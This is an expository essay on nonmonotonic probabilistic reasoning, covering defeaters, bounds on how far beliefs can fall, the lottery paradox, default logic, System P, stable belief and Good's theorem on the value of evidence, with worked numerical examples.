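# Nonmonotonic probabilistic reasoning: how new information undoes a bounded agent's conclusions

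## How new information can undo a probable conclusion

In nonmonotonic probabilistic reasoning, someone accepts a conclusion because it is probable and may have to withdraw it after learning another fact. For example, a person who sees wet streets infers that it has rained, then drops the inference after noticing that the rooftops are dry and remembering that the street cleaners come today. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), which traces the formal study of such reasoning to a handful of logicians and computer scientists in the late 1970s. The subject matters in practice to any agent, human or machine, that cannot recompute all its beliefs after each observation. It matters even more to an agent that must decide whether to trust its own future conclusions or those of a successor it builds.

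The term "nonmonotonic" comes from a contrast with classical logic. From "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" it follows that Socrates is mortal, and no further premise can undo that conclusion. Inference of this kind is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Grosof (2013), in *Non-Monotonicity in Probabilistic Reasoning*, extends this definition to any rule for drawing conclusions. A rule is nonmonotonic if adding premises removes a conclusion in at least one case, and a conclusion is defeasible if some additional premises would remove it.

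Probabilistic reasoning is nonmonotonic, as a simple count shows. Suppose a reserve has 1,000 birds, of which 950 can fly. Of the 50 that cannot, 20 are penguins. An agent that knows only that Tweety is one of these birds should give "Tweety flies" a probability of 950/1,000, or 0.95. If it then learns that Tweety is a penguin, it should count only the 20 penguins. None of them can fly, so the probability falls to 0, even though Tweety is still one of the reserve's birds and 95 per cent of them can still fly.

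Striking out the cases that new information excludes and counting among the rest is conditioning, the standard Bayesian update: on learning E, the agent replaces P(G), its probability for a claim G, by P(G given E). A fact such as "Tweety is a penguin", which wrecks a conclusion that was probable before, is a defeater. Some defeaters make the conclusion improbable, as this one does. Others only remove its support. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Non-Monotonic Inference*, goes through a well-known case of the second sort. Most Quakers are pacifists and most Republicans are not. Someone who hears that Nixon is a Quaker may conclude that he is a pacifist; on hearing that he is also a Republican, and knowing no figures for Republican Quakers, that person can conclude nothing either way. (Kyburg's and Grosof's papers both date from the 1980s; 2013 is the year of the online copies.)

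### Theorems, accepted conclusions and degrees of belief

People often call probabilistic reasoning nonmonotonic without saying what it is that fails to last, and the answer differs from case to case.

Conclusions deduced from the axioms of probability and a set of stated probabilities remain true when more information is added, so this kind of reasoning is monotonic, like the rest of mathematics. Grosof gives the example of Igor, who has more than three drinks on 30 per cent of evenings and gets into a fight on 60 per cent of those. He therefore fights on at least 18 per cent of all evenings, since 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If we add that he fights on 20 per cent of the other evenings, the figure becomes exactly 0.18 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. The new conclusion is more precise, but it is still true that he fights on at least 18 per cent of evenings. Similarly, in the reserve, "P(flies given bird) = 0.95"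 is still correct after the news about Tweety, but it is no longer the probability the agent needs.

An accepted conclusion is more fragile. Suppose the agent follows a threshold rule: it accepts G on evidence A, and from then on treats G as true, whenever P(G given A) is at least 0.9. It then adds "Tweety flies" to its beliefs and has to remove it on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Kyburg reserves the term "probabilistic inference" for the step of accepting a conclusion. In his view, updating probabilities on new evidence is strictly deductive, and the agent takes a risk when it goes beyond the probabilities and asserts the sentence. Philosophers have disputed since 1961 whether any threshold rule is sound.

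Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, also calls reasoning with degrees of belief nonmonotonic, because plausibility can both rise and fall as information accumulates. In the paper's example, a reasoner thinks it unlikely that Tim can fly, then more likely on hearing that Tim is a bird, and less likely again on hearing that Tim is sick. But the reasoner has retracted nothing, because it never asserted that Tim can or can't fly. An agent that held only degrees of belief, and computed each of them correctly from all its evidence, would never have to retract anything.

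Few agents have all the probabilities they need. In another of Grosof's examples, 10 per cent of the cars from a certain maker break down within their first 1,000 miles. Given only that figure and the axioms of probability, the failure rate for one particular model could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. An agent with no better information would usually assume 10 per cent, then replace that figure if it learned that the model's own rate was 5 per cent. It would then be retracting a probability. Using probabilities instead of flat assertions therefore doesn't fully protect an agent from retractions if it fills gaps by assumption.

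### How far one fact can lower a probability

Probability theory does put a limit on the loss. Let A be what the agent knows already, G its conclusion and B the next fact. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(not-G given A and B) = P(not-G and B given A) / P(B given A).

The cases where not-G and B both hold are some of the cases where not-G holds, so the numerator cannot exceed P(not-G given A). Hence

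P(not-G given A and B) ≤ P(not-G given A) / P(B given A).

The agent's doubt is the probability it assigns to not-G. Learning B can multiply this doubt by at most 1/P(B given A), so only a surprising fact can increase it greatly. If G has probability 0.99, the doubt is 0.01, and it must grow more than tenfold for G to fall below 0.9. That can happen only if P(B given A) is below 0.1.

If G fails in 10 of 1,000 cases, B does the most damage when it holds in all 10. The probability of G given B is then 0.9 if B holds in 100 cases altogether, 0.8 if it holds in 50, and 0 if it holds only in those 10. In the reserve, the doubt about Tweety was 0.05 and the probability of "penguin" was only 0.02. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.5, which rules out nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. In the car example, the same inequality limits the model's failure rate to 20 per cent if the model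 makes up half of the maker's output, but sets no limit if it makes up a tenth or less.

The principle of Cautious Monotony is a qualitative relative of this bound. Under it, if A supports both G and B, then A together with B still supports G. Many logicians treat this as a minimum requirement on defeasible reasoning. A threshold rule nearly satisfies the principle but can violate it. Suppose that in 100 cases G holds in 90, B holds in 90, and both hold in 80. At a threshold of 0.9, the agent accepts both G and B. When it then learns that B is true, the probability of G falls to 80/90, or about 0.889, and the agent must give up G even though it has only confirmed something it already believed. *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* gives exact intervals for this kind of degradation under Cautious Monotony and the other rules of System P, a standard set of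 rules for defeasible inference.

The bound also covers a series of facts, if B stands for all of them together, but it weakens quickly as the series grows. If ten observations each had a probability of 0.7 given the earlier ones, their joint probability is about 0.028, and an initial doubt of 0.01 could have grown to 0.35. After twenty such observations the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the doubt. An agent that observes the world for years therefore needs a different kind of guarantee.

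### A lifetime of observations

That guarantee starts from a simple identity. Before the agent finds out whether E is true,

P(G) = P(G given E) × P(E) + P(G given not-E) × P(not-E).

An agent's present probability equals the average of the probabilities it might hold after learning something new, each weighted by its chance of coming about. This is called conservation of expected evidence. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, also calls it the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. In the reserve, the agent has a 2 per cent chance of learning that Tweety is a penguin, which would lower its probability from 0.95 to 0. It has a 98 per cent chance of learning that Tweety is not a penguin, which would raise its probability to 950/980, or about 0.969. The likely small rise offsets the unlikely large fall, so the average is still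 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 950/980 = 0.95.

This constraint is tight for a confident agent. A belief at 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01, so its expected rise is at most 0.01. The expected fall must equal the expected rise, so it is also at most 0.01. Large falls are possible but must be rare. At any date fixed in advance, the chance that the doubt has grown from 0.01 to 0.5 or more is at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, because a larger chance would by itself raise the average doubt above 0.01.

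Even if a belief has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing on each of a thousand dates, an agent that checks it on all of them is not almost certain to see it collapse. This follows from a theorem in Jean Ville's 1939 thesis. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value; a supermartingale is one whose expected next value is no higher than its present value. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy, 2025) starts from the version of the theorem which states that a supermartingale that never goes below zero has a probability of at most M/C of ever reaching the level C, where M is its expected starting value. This bound applies to all dates together, so it does not grow with the number of dates.

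An agent's doubt in G is such a quantity. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) gives the general construction, the Doob martingale, which follows the expected value of one fixed unknown quantity as information comes in. If that quantity is 1 when G is false and 0 when G is true, its expected value at each moment is the agent's doubt. With a starting value of 0.01 and a level of 0.5, the theorem gives a bound of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. By the agent's own probabilities, the chance that a belief of 0.99 ever falls to 0.5 or below is therefore at most 2 per cent, however long the agent lives and however often it checks.

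We can prove the bound by supposing that the agent stops observing when its doubt first reaches 0.5 and otherwise carries on. Stopping early cannot raise the average doubt, so the average at the end is still at most 0.01. Each run that stopped contributes a doubt of at least 0.5, so if these runs made up more than 2 per cent of the total, they alone would push the average above 0.01. The 2 per cent bound cannot be lowered, because a single test can attain it. The test raises the doubt to 0.5 with probability 0.02 and otherwise removes it.

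In general, the probability that a belief of p ever falls to q or lower is at most (1 − p)/(1 − q). This bound gives less protection near a threshold. A conclusion accepted at 0.99 has up to a 10 per cent chance of ever falling to 0.9, and for one that has only just reached 0.9 the bound is 1, which gives no protection. The bound also applies only to chances calculated from the agent's own probabilities. If only 80 of every 100 claims that it rates at 0.99 are true, and the evidence eventually settles them all, its belief in the other 20 will collapse without contradicting the bound.

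### What the limits assume

Suppose an informant knows the bird and mentions only features that suggest it cannot fly. There are 20 such features, and each occurs in half of flightless birds and a quarter of flying ones, independently of the others. A typical flying bird has five of them, and the informant truthfully reports those five. Each report doubles the odds against flight, so the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 32 to 19, and the probability of flight drops from 0.95 to about 0.37. If the agent had known that the informant reports every such feature the bird has, it would have counted the 15 unmentioned features as absent and arrived at about 0.996. When someone else chooses which facts the agent learns, both guarantees require it to condition on what that person reported and what they left out, rather than on the reported facts alone. A person who selects which mathematical theorems to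 show the agent can mislead it in a similar way.

The guarantees also require that the agent actually updates by conditioning. Small errors matter if they tend in one direction. Suppose sloppy updating lets the doubt drift upwards by as much as 0.001 per observation on average. The chance that a doubt of 0.01 reaches 0.5 within N observations is then at most (0.01 + 0.001 × N)/0.5. This bound is 22 per cent for 100 observations, and by 490 it reaches 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. Koolen and colleagues describe such upward pushes in terms of betting. A large win is less surprising for a gambler who receives a steady subsidy, because he can keep making new all-or-nothing attempts, while a gambler with a fixed stake can make only one.

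The remaining assumption, that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, is the hardest for a real agent to meet. Suppose the birds in the reserve wear rings numbered from 1 to 1,000, and the penguins are the 20 birds whose numbers are multiples of 49. The agent knows this and reads the number 637 on Tweety's ring. If it does no arithmetic, it still assigns a probability of 0.95 to Tweety flying. Later it works out that 637 is 13 times 49, and the probability falls to 0, although the agent has observed nothing new since reading the ring. An agent that knew all the consequences of its beliefs would have gone to 0 as soon as it read the number. Both guarantees rest on averages over what the agent might observe, not what it might work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most research on defeasible reasoning deals with retractions caused by new premises,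 while retractions caused by further analysis of the old ones have had less attention.

### Stored conclusions

Bounded agents, which have limited computing power, save effort by storing conclusions without the calculations behind them, and this makes the conclusions harder to revise. For example, an agent might calculate that Tweety very probably flies, but store only "Tweety flies". From this it infers that Tweety's enclosure needs a roof, and stores that too. If it later learns that Tweety is a penguin, it should remove both entries. To do so, it must notice that the news affects them and then recompute them, but it lacks the information to recompute them because it kept no record that "Tweety flies" was based only on "Tweety is a bird".

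Storing the number 0.95 next to the sentence is of limited help. To condition on "penguin", the agent needs P(flies given bird and penguin), which it cannot calculate from 0.95 alone. Without a record of its grounds, the agent also cannot tell new evidence from old, and may count the same evidence twice. For example, if a second person remarks that Tweety has feathers, the agent should not raise its estimate, because it has already counted Tweety as a bird and every bird has feathers.

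The obvious remedy is for the agent to keep all its evidence and recompute every probability when it learns something new. Kyburg regards the amount of computation this requires as the most serious objection to probable inference. What is probable depends on the whole body of evidence, so any addition calls for recomputing every probability behind the accepted beliefs. He replies that rival systems of defeasible reasoning also have to revise their networks after each update, and that a new fact leaves most probabilities unchanged. The reply is fair, but it gives the agent no way to identify the few that have changed. Each recomputation can also be slow. Peharz points out that exact inference is NP-hard in almost all probabilistic models, which means that no one knows a method that is fast in every case, and that the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Probabilistic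 circuits, which he studies, are models whose structure is restricted so that exact answers can be computed quickly, but they help an agent only if it can fit what it knows into such a model.

The damage bound suggests a routine that takes less computation, in which the agent rechecks a conclusion only after a surprising observation. For each stored conclusion, it would keep the original doubt and a running product of the probabilities of everything observed since. As long as the doubt divided by the product is at most 0.1, the conclusion still has a probability of at least 0.9. But a series of unsurprising observations can also force a recheck. With a doubt of 0.01 and observations of probability 0.7, the ratio exceeds 0.1 at the seventh observation. The agent also has to compute the probabilities of the observations.

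Kyburg suspects that accepting conclusions and building on them may still be the only computationally feasible approach, but he proposes building systems that work this way and systems that don't, and comparing them. If he is right, a bounded agent will always hold some beliefs that its own evidence no longer supports. Even on the favourable assumptions, an agent that stores 1,000 conclusions at 0.99 each must allow for as many as 20 of them falling to 0.5 or below at some time, and it cannot tell which ones without the calculations behind them. The same is true of a successor that inherits the conclusions without the calculations.

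## The dispute over high probability as a rule of inference, from 1961

The standard objection to threshold rules is the lottery paradox, from Henry Kyburg's 1961 book *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief*. Suppose a lottery has ten tickets, exactly one of which wins, and an agent accepts anything with a probability of at least 0.9. Each ticket loses with probability 0.9, so the agent accepts "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on up to ticket 10. It also accepts that one ticket wins, since that is certain. If the agent may combine accepted sentences using classical logic, it can derive a contradiction, and from that any sentence at all. A stricter threshold leads to the same contradiction in a larger lottery, such as one with 1,000 tickets for a threshold of 0.999.

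Kyburg kept the threshold and gave up the assumption that an agent which accepts P and accepts Q must also accept "P and Q". The agent can still accept anything that follows from a single accepted sentence, because it is at least as probable as that sentence, but a conclusion that depends on several accepted sentences together may fall below the threshold. In *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Kyburg (2013) describes how someone with such beliefs would answer questions about a lottery. They would say that ticket 3 will not win, but if asked whether tickets 3 and 7 will both lose, they would say that they don't know and that the probability is 0.8.

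Kyburg gives a laboratory example with the same structure. Someone measures blood sugar by a method whose error exceeds 0.05 units less than once in 1,000 readings. This person has to rely on each reading, but must also expect at least one error that large among a million readings. These beliefs are inconsistent, but they cause no difficulty unless a plan depends on very many of them at once. A plan that needs 700 correct readings, for example, may have only a 30 per cent chance of success. Kyburg answers that an argument obliges us to accept its conclusion only if we accept the conjunction of its premises. That is sound advice, but following it requires the agent to calculate the probability of the conjunction, and the agent accepted the premises to avoid such calculations.

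For Kyburg, the threshold should depend on the stakes. If no decision involves stakes more lopsided than ten to one, an agent can treat a probability above 0.9 as certainty without acting differently. The agent then cannot rely on the accepted claim for bets at longer odds. Someone who is only 99 per cent sure that a coin is roughly fair should not bet at a thousand to one that twelve tosses won't all be heads, even though the bet would be good if the coin were fair. *Rational Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1988) goes further and treats a tentative conclusion as a decision to bet instead of an assertion of fact. On that view the lottery involves no contradiction, because making ten modest bets, each against one ticket, is different from making a single bet against all ten.

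All of this concerns acceptance, which Kyburg distinguishes from the deductive calculation of probabilities. For example, a statistician who accepts an interval estimate for an unknown average may have to withdraw it if a further sample supports a different interval.

### Defaults and recorded reasons

Most AI researchers of the 1980s looked for nonmonotonic rules that used no numbers. Kyburg suspects that they avoided probability because of a 1969 article by John McCarthy and Pat Hayes. McCarthy and Hayes objected that people rarely have the information to assign numerical probabilities, and that nobody knew how to assign them sensibly to statements containing "all" or "some". Kyburg replies that people may know enough to assign approximate probabilities, and that by 1966 logicians had published ways to assign probabilities to such statements.

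Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980 is the clearest of the alternatives. A default is a rule of the form "if A, and nothing you believe contradicts C, conclude C". The default "if it is a bird, and nothing you believe contradicts its flying, conclude that it flies" lets an agent conclude that Tweety flies without knowing what proportion of birds fly. In the lottery, the natural default is "unless you know that a ticket wins, conclude that it loses". The agent can apply this to any nine tickets, and the tenth must then be the winner. Default logic therefore yields ten complete sets of conclusions, called extensions, each with its own winner. An agent can hardly use these to plan. Similarly, suppose John's wife lives in Toronto and his employer is in Vancouver. If one default says that people live where their spouses live and another that they live where their employers are, there is one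 extension for each city. Someone who reasoned by probability would accept only that he lives in one or the other. Kyburg argues that, in general, the lottery is as much a problem for the rivals of probabilistic acceptance as for acceptance itself.

Truth-maintenance systems store each conclusion with the reasons for it, so that when a reason no longer holds, they can find and withdraw everything that depended on it. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version tags every conclusion with the assumptions behind it. An agent that had tagged "the enclosure needs a roof" with "Tweety is a normal bird" could withdraw that conclusion as soon as it learned that Tweety is a penguin, which an agent that stores only conclusions cannot do.

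The tags alone don't measure doubt. A conclusion that rests on 50 assumptions looks as secure as one that rests on a single assumption, but if each assumption has a doubt of 0.01, the probability that all 50 are true may be as low as 0.5. When ten assumptions cannot all be true, as in the lottery, the record shows the conflict but gives no reason to drop one before another.

Grosof's account covers both ways of reasoning. He treats statements such as "P(G given A) is at least 0.9" as premises in an ordinary logic, and the conclusions are lower bounds on other probabilities. An update is nonmonotonic if it makes some lower bound fall. Only the assumptions an agent adds to fill gaps can cause this, and Grosof formulates them as assumptions of independence. When two of them conflict, the one based on the more specific class takes priority. In his car example, the agent assumes the model's figure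 of 5 per cent for the model's station wagons, not the maker's 10. Grosof leaves open which of these assumptions an agent should make, and in what order of priority.

### Why certainties do not attach to rules

Many expert systems of the period did use numbers, but they attached them to rules. MYCIN, a program for medical diagnosis, used rules of the form "if A then B, with certainty c". Judea Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* contains the main case against applying such rules one at a time. A logical rule "if A then B" lets an agent conclude B as soon as it has A, whatever else it knows and however it learned A. But a conditional probability P(B given A) = c fixes the agent's probability for B only while A is all the relevant information it has, so other knowledge, including how it learned A, can change that probability.

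Chaining rules that each hold with high probability can lead to an unsupported conclusion. Suppose the street cleaners nearly always leave the streets wet, and wet streets usually mean rain. A program that chains the two rules concludes from the cleaners' visit that it has probably rained. But the visit accounts for the water and makes rain less likely than the wet streets alone would suggest. Peharz calls this pattern "explaining away" and gives the example of a doctoral student with bad experimental results who finds a bug in the code and then worries less that the whole theory is wrong.

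The usual numerical example is a burglar alarm in earthquake country. In Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a burglary has probability 0.001 and an earthquake, independently, 0.002. The alarm goes off with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.94 if only a burglary does, 0.29 if only an earthquake does, and 0.001 if neither does. Over a million days, it goes off on about 940 days with a burglary, 579 with an earthquake and no burglary, and 997 with neither. That makes 2,516 days, so the probability of a burglary given the alarm is 940/2,516, or about 0.37. An earthquake occurred on about 581 of those days, and about two of them also had a burglary, so once the agent hears of an earthquake, the probability of a burglary falls to about 0.003.

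The rule "if the alarm sounds, burglary with certainty 0.37" was correct before the news of the earthquake and is wrong by a factor of more than 100 afterwards, although the alarm is still ringing. Grosof's default would also fail here, because with no figure for alarm and earthquake together, it would carry over the 0.37 from the alarm alone. Adding "if there is an earthquake, burglary is less likely" would not repair the rules, because without the alarm, an earthquake has no bearing on burglary in this model.

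Writing a separate rule for every combination of evidence would take 2ⁿ rules for n yes-or-no facts. Pearl's Bayesian networks store the probability of each event given its direct causes, which takes six numbers here, and compute the other probabilities from these. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013) notes that the number of probabilities needed for a single event still grows exponentially with the number of its direct causes, though Kim and Pearl's method can often derive them from simpler ones. For instance, if a burglary and an earthquake act on the alarm independently, the chance that it stays silent when both occur is about 0.06 × 0.71, or 0.043, close to the textbook's 0.05.

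Part of the disagreement was about what the number on a rule means. *Rules, Belief Functions and Default Logic* (online copy 2013) reports Pearl's criticism of how Dempster-Shafer theory, a rival calculus of uncertainty, usually represents such rules. Suppose "if A then C" and "if not A then C" both carry 0.9. If these are conditional probabilities, C must have probability 0.9, since either A or not A holds. In the Dempster-Shafer representation, 0.9 is the chance that the agent knows the rule to be true. An agent that doesn't know whether A holds needs both rules to reach C, and the chance of having both is 0.81. The paper defends the representation, and 0.81 is a correct lower bound when the number measures a rule's reliability. The result is wrong when someone supplies a frequency and the program treats it as a reliability.

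### Arbitrarily high probability

In the 1960s and 1970s, Ernest Adams developed a way to reason from high probability without fixing a threshold. He read "if A then B" as a claim that P(B given A) is very high, and asked which conclusions must be as probable as we like when the premises are probable enough. *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* gives his definition. A set of premises entails a conclusion if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every probability function that gives each premise at least 1 − δ gives the conclusion at least 1 − ε.

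Conjunction passes this test, since "B and C" has a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever B and C each have a probability of at least 1 − ε/2. The lottery causes no contradiction either, because its premises cannot all be arbitrarily probable. If each of ten tickets wins with probability at most δ, then the probability that some ticket wins is at most 10δ, which can reach 1 − δ only if δ is at least 1/11. In Adams's logic, such a set of premises is inconsistent.

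In 1990 Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, reached the same rules without using probability. Their basic statement is "if A, normally B", and they asked which rules any sensible set of such statements should obey. The resulting system, System P, contains these:

- Reflexivity: if A, normally A.
- Left Logical Equivalence: logically equivalent premises have the same normal consequences.
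- Right Weakening: if A normally gives B, it normally gives whatever follows logically from B.
- Cut: if A normally gives B, and A and B together normally give C, then A normally gives C.
- Cautious Monotony: if A normally gives both B and C, then A and B together normally give C.
- Or: if A normally gives C and B normally gives C, then "A or B" normally gives C.

These imply the rule And, by which A normally gives "B and C" if it normally gives B and normally gives C. To give the system a meaning, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor imagine a reasoner who ranks some states of affairs as more normal than others, and who concludes B from A when B holds in all the most normal states where A holds. They proved that a set of statements obeys System P exactly when some ranking of this kind produces it. The ranking need not cover every pair of states.

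System P handles the penguin example well. The premises are that penguins are normally birds, that penguins normally don't fly and that birds normally do. Cautious Monotony then implies that penguins that are birds normally don't fly, so the more specific information takes precedence without a separate instruction. The system also implies that birds are normally not penguins. This is because, if each premise has a doubt of at most δ, at least a share 1 − 2δ of penguins are flightless birds, but flightless birds are at most a share δ of all birds. The number of penguins is therefore at most δ/(1 − 2δ) times the number of birds, or about 5.6 per cent of it when δ is 0.05.

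The position of "normally" can change whether such a statement is true. "If it is a penguin, it normally flies" is false, while "normally, a bird either is not a penguin or flies" is true. In the reserve of 1,000 birds, none of the 20 penguins can fly, but the second statement holds for the other 980 birds because they are not penguins. Kraus and colleagues point out that circumscription, McCarthy's method of assuming as few abnormalities as possible, translates the two statements into logically equivalent formulas unless the user adds priorities by hand.

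System P is also very cautious. It does not let an agent infer from "birds normally fly" that green birds normally fly, even if nothing the agent knows connects colour with flight. Kraus and colleagues think such conclusions should follow, and they discuss a stronger rule, Rational Monotony. Under this rule, if A normally gives C and does not normally rule out B, then A and B together should normally give C. For example, someone who expects a great party and does not expect Peter to stay away should still expect a great party if Peter comes.

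Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, show that the relations that obey this rule as well as System P are exactly those that can be produced by a complete ranking of states, or equivalently by a probability function that allows infinitesimal values. It is easy to see why such a probability function obeys the rule. Suppose the doubt about C given A is infinitesimal, and B has some ordinary positive probability given A. Learning B at most divides the doubt by that probability, as in the damage bound, and an infinitesimal divided by an ordinary positive number is still infinitesimal. But an agent whose doubts come from counting birds has no infinitesimal doubts, so the rules are not guaranteed to hold for it.

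### A fixed threshold against the rules

Kraus and colleagues remark that Cut and Cautious Monotony fail if "if A, normally B" is read as "P(B given A) is above q" for some fixed q below 1. *Precise Propagation* calculates how much probability can be lost between the premises and the conclusion under each rule. In the table below, the premises have doubts of at most e₁ and e₂, and the last column gives the lowest probability the conclusion can have when both premises have a probability of exactly 0.9.

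| Rule | Largest doubt about the conclusion | Lowest probability from premises at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| And | e₁ + e₂ | 0.80 |
| Cut | e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂ | 0.81 |
| Or | (e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂)/(1 − e₁e₂) | 0.818 |
| Cautious Monotony | e₁/(1 − e₂) | 0.889 |

Each of these rules can yield a conclusion whose probability is below the threshold that its premises met. This may be surprising for Or, but an example with 11 cases shows it. A and B are both true in nine of them, and C holds in all nine. Only A is true in the tenth and only B in the eleventh, and C fails in both. C therefore holds in 9 of the 10 cases of A and 9 of the 10 cases of B, but in only 9 of the 11 cases of "A or B".

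Cautious Monotony loses the least probability. If a conclusion and an expected fact each have probability 1 − e, the conclusion keeps a probability of at least 1 − e/(1 − e) after the agent learns the fact. But the doubt grows with every further confirmation, and the ten-ticket lottery reaches the worst case at every step. The agent accepts that ticket 10 loses, at probability 0.9. When it learns that ticket 1 has lost, that probability falls to 8/9. It is 4/5 after five such confirmations and 1/2 after eight. After the ninth, ticket 10 is the winner. The agent already believed each fact it learned, so if it rechecked its conclusions only when news contradicted a belief, it would have rechecked nothing until ticket 9 had lost.

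Rational Monotony can lose much more probability in a single step. Suppose C holds in 90 of 100 cases of A, and B holds in 20. All ten cases where C fails are cases of B. The agent accepts C but does not accept not-B, which has a probability of only 0.8, so the rule requires it to keep accepting C when it learns B. But C holds in only 10 of the 20 cases of B, so its probability has fallen to 0.5.

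These losses add up along a chain of reasoning. *Precise Propagation* gives an example about a party. If Linda comes, the party will be great (with probability at least 0.95), and Steve will come too (at least 0.8). If both come, it won't be noisy (at least 0.9). If it isn't noisy, it won't be great (at least 0.8). The rules of System P imply that Linda normally doesn't come, because if she did, the party would be both great and quiet, and quiet parties normally aren't great. With these numbers, the same derivation guarantees only a probability of 0.47 that she stays away, so someone who relied on the rules alone would plan on her absence without a guarantee that it is more likely than not.

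### Stable belief and belief by odds

One later response, which Hannes Leitgeb developed from about 2012, keeps logical closure and requires a belief to have a stably high probability, not just a high one. As *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains it, the probability must stay above the threshold after the agent learns anything that doesn't logically rule the belief out.

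Suppose a colleague is at the office with probability 0.4, at home with 0.3, in the library with 0.2 and abroad with 0.1. The probability that she is in town is 0.9. Of all the news compatible with her being in town, learning that she is in the library or abroad lowers this probability the most, to 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. The belief is therefore stable for a threshold of one half. In general, a claim is stable at one half exactly when each possibility in which it is true is more probable than all the possibilities in which it is false combined. A bounded agent can store such a belief without the calculations behind it and keep it without rechecking it through any number of observations, as long as they don't contradict it, whereas a fixed threshold alone doesn't guarantee this.

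*On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) studies when the plain threshold rule already gives beliefs that are closed under logical deduction, and notes that stability is a stronger requirement. In the colleague example, an agent with a threshold of 0.9 accepts only "she is in town" and whatever follows from it, so no contradiction can arise. But the news about the library lowers the probability of "she is in town" well below 0.9, so the agent's beliefs are consistent but not stable.

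Requiring stability may leave an agent with very few beliefs, and which ones it has depends on how finely it divides the possibilities. In the lottery, it can no longer believe that ticket 1 loses, because it might learn that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. If the agent distinguishes only "ticket 1 wins" from "ticket 1 loses", it can believe this again. Even considering an unrelated matter can make a belief unstable. Suppose G has probability 0.99, and the agent also considers the results of seven tosses of a fair coin. Each of the 128 possible sequences has, together with G, a probability of about 0.0077, less than the 0.01 for not-G. If the agent learns that either G is false or the tosses came out in one particular sequence, the probability of G falls to about 0.44.

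*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects stability altogether, including the informal idea that rational belief should be stable in the way Leitgeb claims. The paper also notes that, despite the name, his conditions relate probabilities, partitions and thresholds at a single time. They describe what an agent's present probabilities can withstand, assuming the agent will update by conditioning. They don't protect a belief against facts that rule it out. No penguin in the reserve can fly, so learning that Tweety is a penguin ends the belief that Tweety flies, however stable that belief was.

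In 2012, Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly proposed a different rule, which compares possibilities by their odds. The agent rejects a possibility when some other one is more than, say, three times as probable, and believes that the truth lies among the rest. In the colleague's case, "office" is four times as probable as "abroad" but only twice as probable as "library", so the agent rejects "abroad" and again believes she is in town.

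All the rules of System P hold exactly for this agent, and error does not accumulate as the rules are applied. The relation "more than three times as probable as" ranks the possibilities in the way Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor require. Conditioning removes some possibilities but leaves the ratios among the others unchanged, so the agent's new beliefs are exactly those given by the old ranking of the remaining possibilities. The seven coin tosses don't undermine the agent's belief in G either, since G remains 99 times as probable as not-G for every sequence of tosses.

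But the rule violates Rational Monotony. When the agent learns that the colleague is neither at the office nor at home, "library" is only twice as probable as "abroad", so it has to stop believing that she is in town, although the news was compatible with everything it believed. Like Leitgeb's rule, this one also depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. If the agent treats a win by each of ten equally likely tickets as a separate possibility, it believes nothing about the winner, but if it compares only "ticket 1 wins" with "ticket 1 loses", it believes that ticket 1 loses. Nor does the rule require a belief to be highly probable. If one possibility has a probability of 0.1 and 900 others have 0.001 each, the agent rejects all 900 and believes the first, although the probability that it is false is 0.9.

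## When an agent should trust its later beliefs: Good's theorem (1967) and the reflection principle (1984)

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers an agent's expected utility, which is the average value of an act's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The proof assumes that the agent will condition on what it learns and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. The result holds even if the agent knows that the evidence may lead it to abandon a conclusion. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

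Suppose the agent at the reserve must decide whether to put a roof on Tweety's enclosure. A roof costs 10, and without one the agent loses 100 if Tweety can fly. The probability that Tweety can fly is 0.95, so leaving the roof off has an expected cost of 95, and the agent builds the roof. Now suppose the agent can first find out, at no cost, whether Tweety is a penguin. In 2 per cent of cases it learns that Tweety is a penguin, gives up the conclusion that Tweety flies, and saves the price of the roof. In the rest it builds the roof as before. The expected cost falls from 10 to 9.8, and all of the saving comes from the cases in which the agent gives up its conclusion.

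The proof is short. Whatever the agent learns, it can still choose the act it would have chosen without looking, and it switches only if another act has a higher expected utility given the new evidence. The informed choice is therefore at least as good as the uninformed one for each possible result, and so also on average, weighting the results by their probabilities. If no result would change the decision, the evidence leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged.

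Free evidence can still make things worse in a particular case. Suppose the agent can learn only whether Tweety swims, and that the swimmers are the 20 penguins and one duck that flies. If the agent learns that Tweety swims, it leaves the roof off, and it loses 100 instead of 10 if Tweety is the duck. But the expected loss is 0.1 + 9.79 = 9.89, which is below 10.

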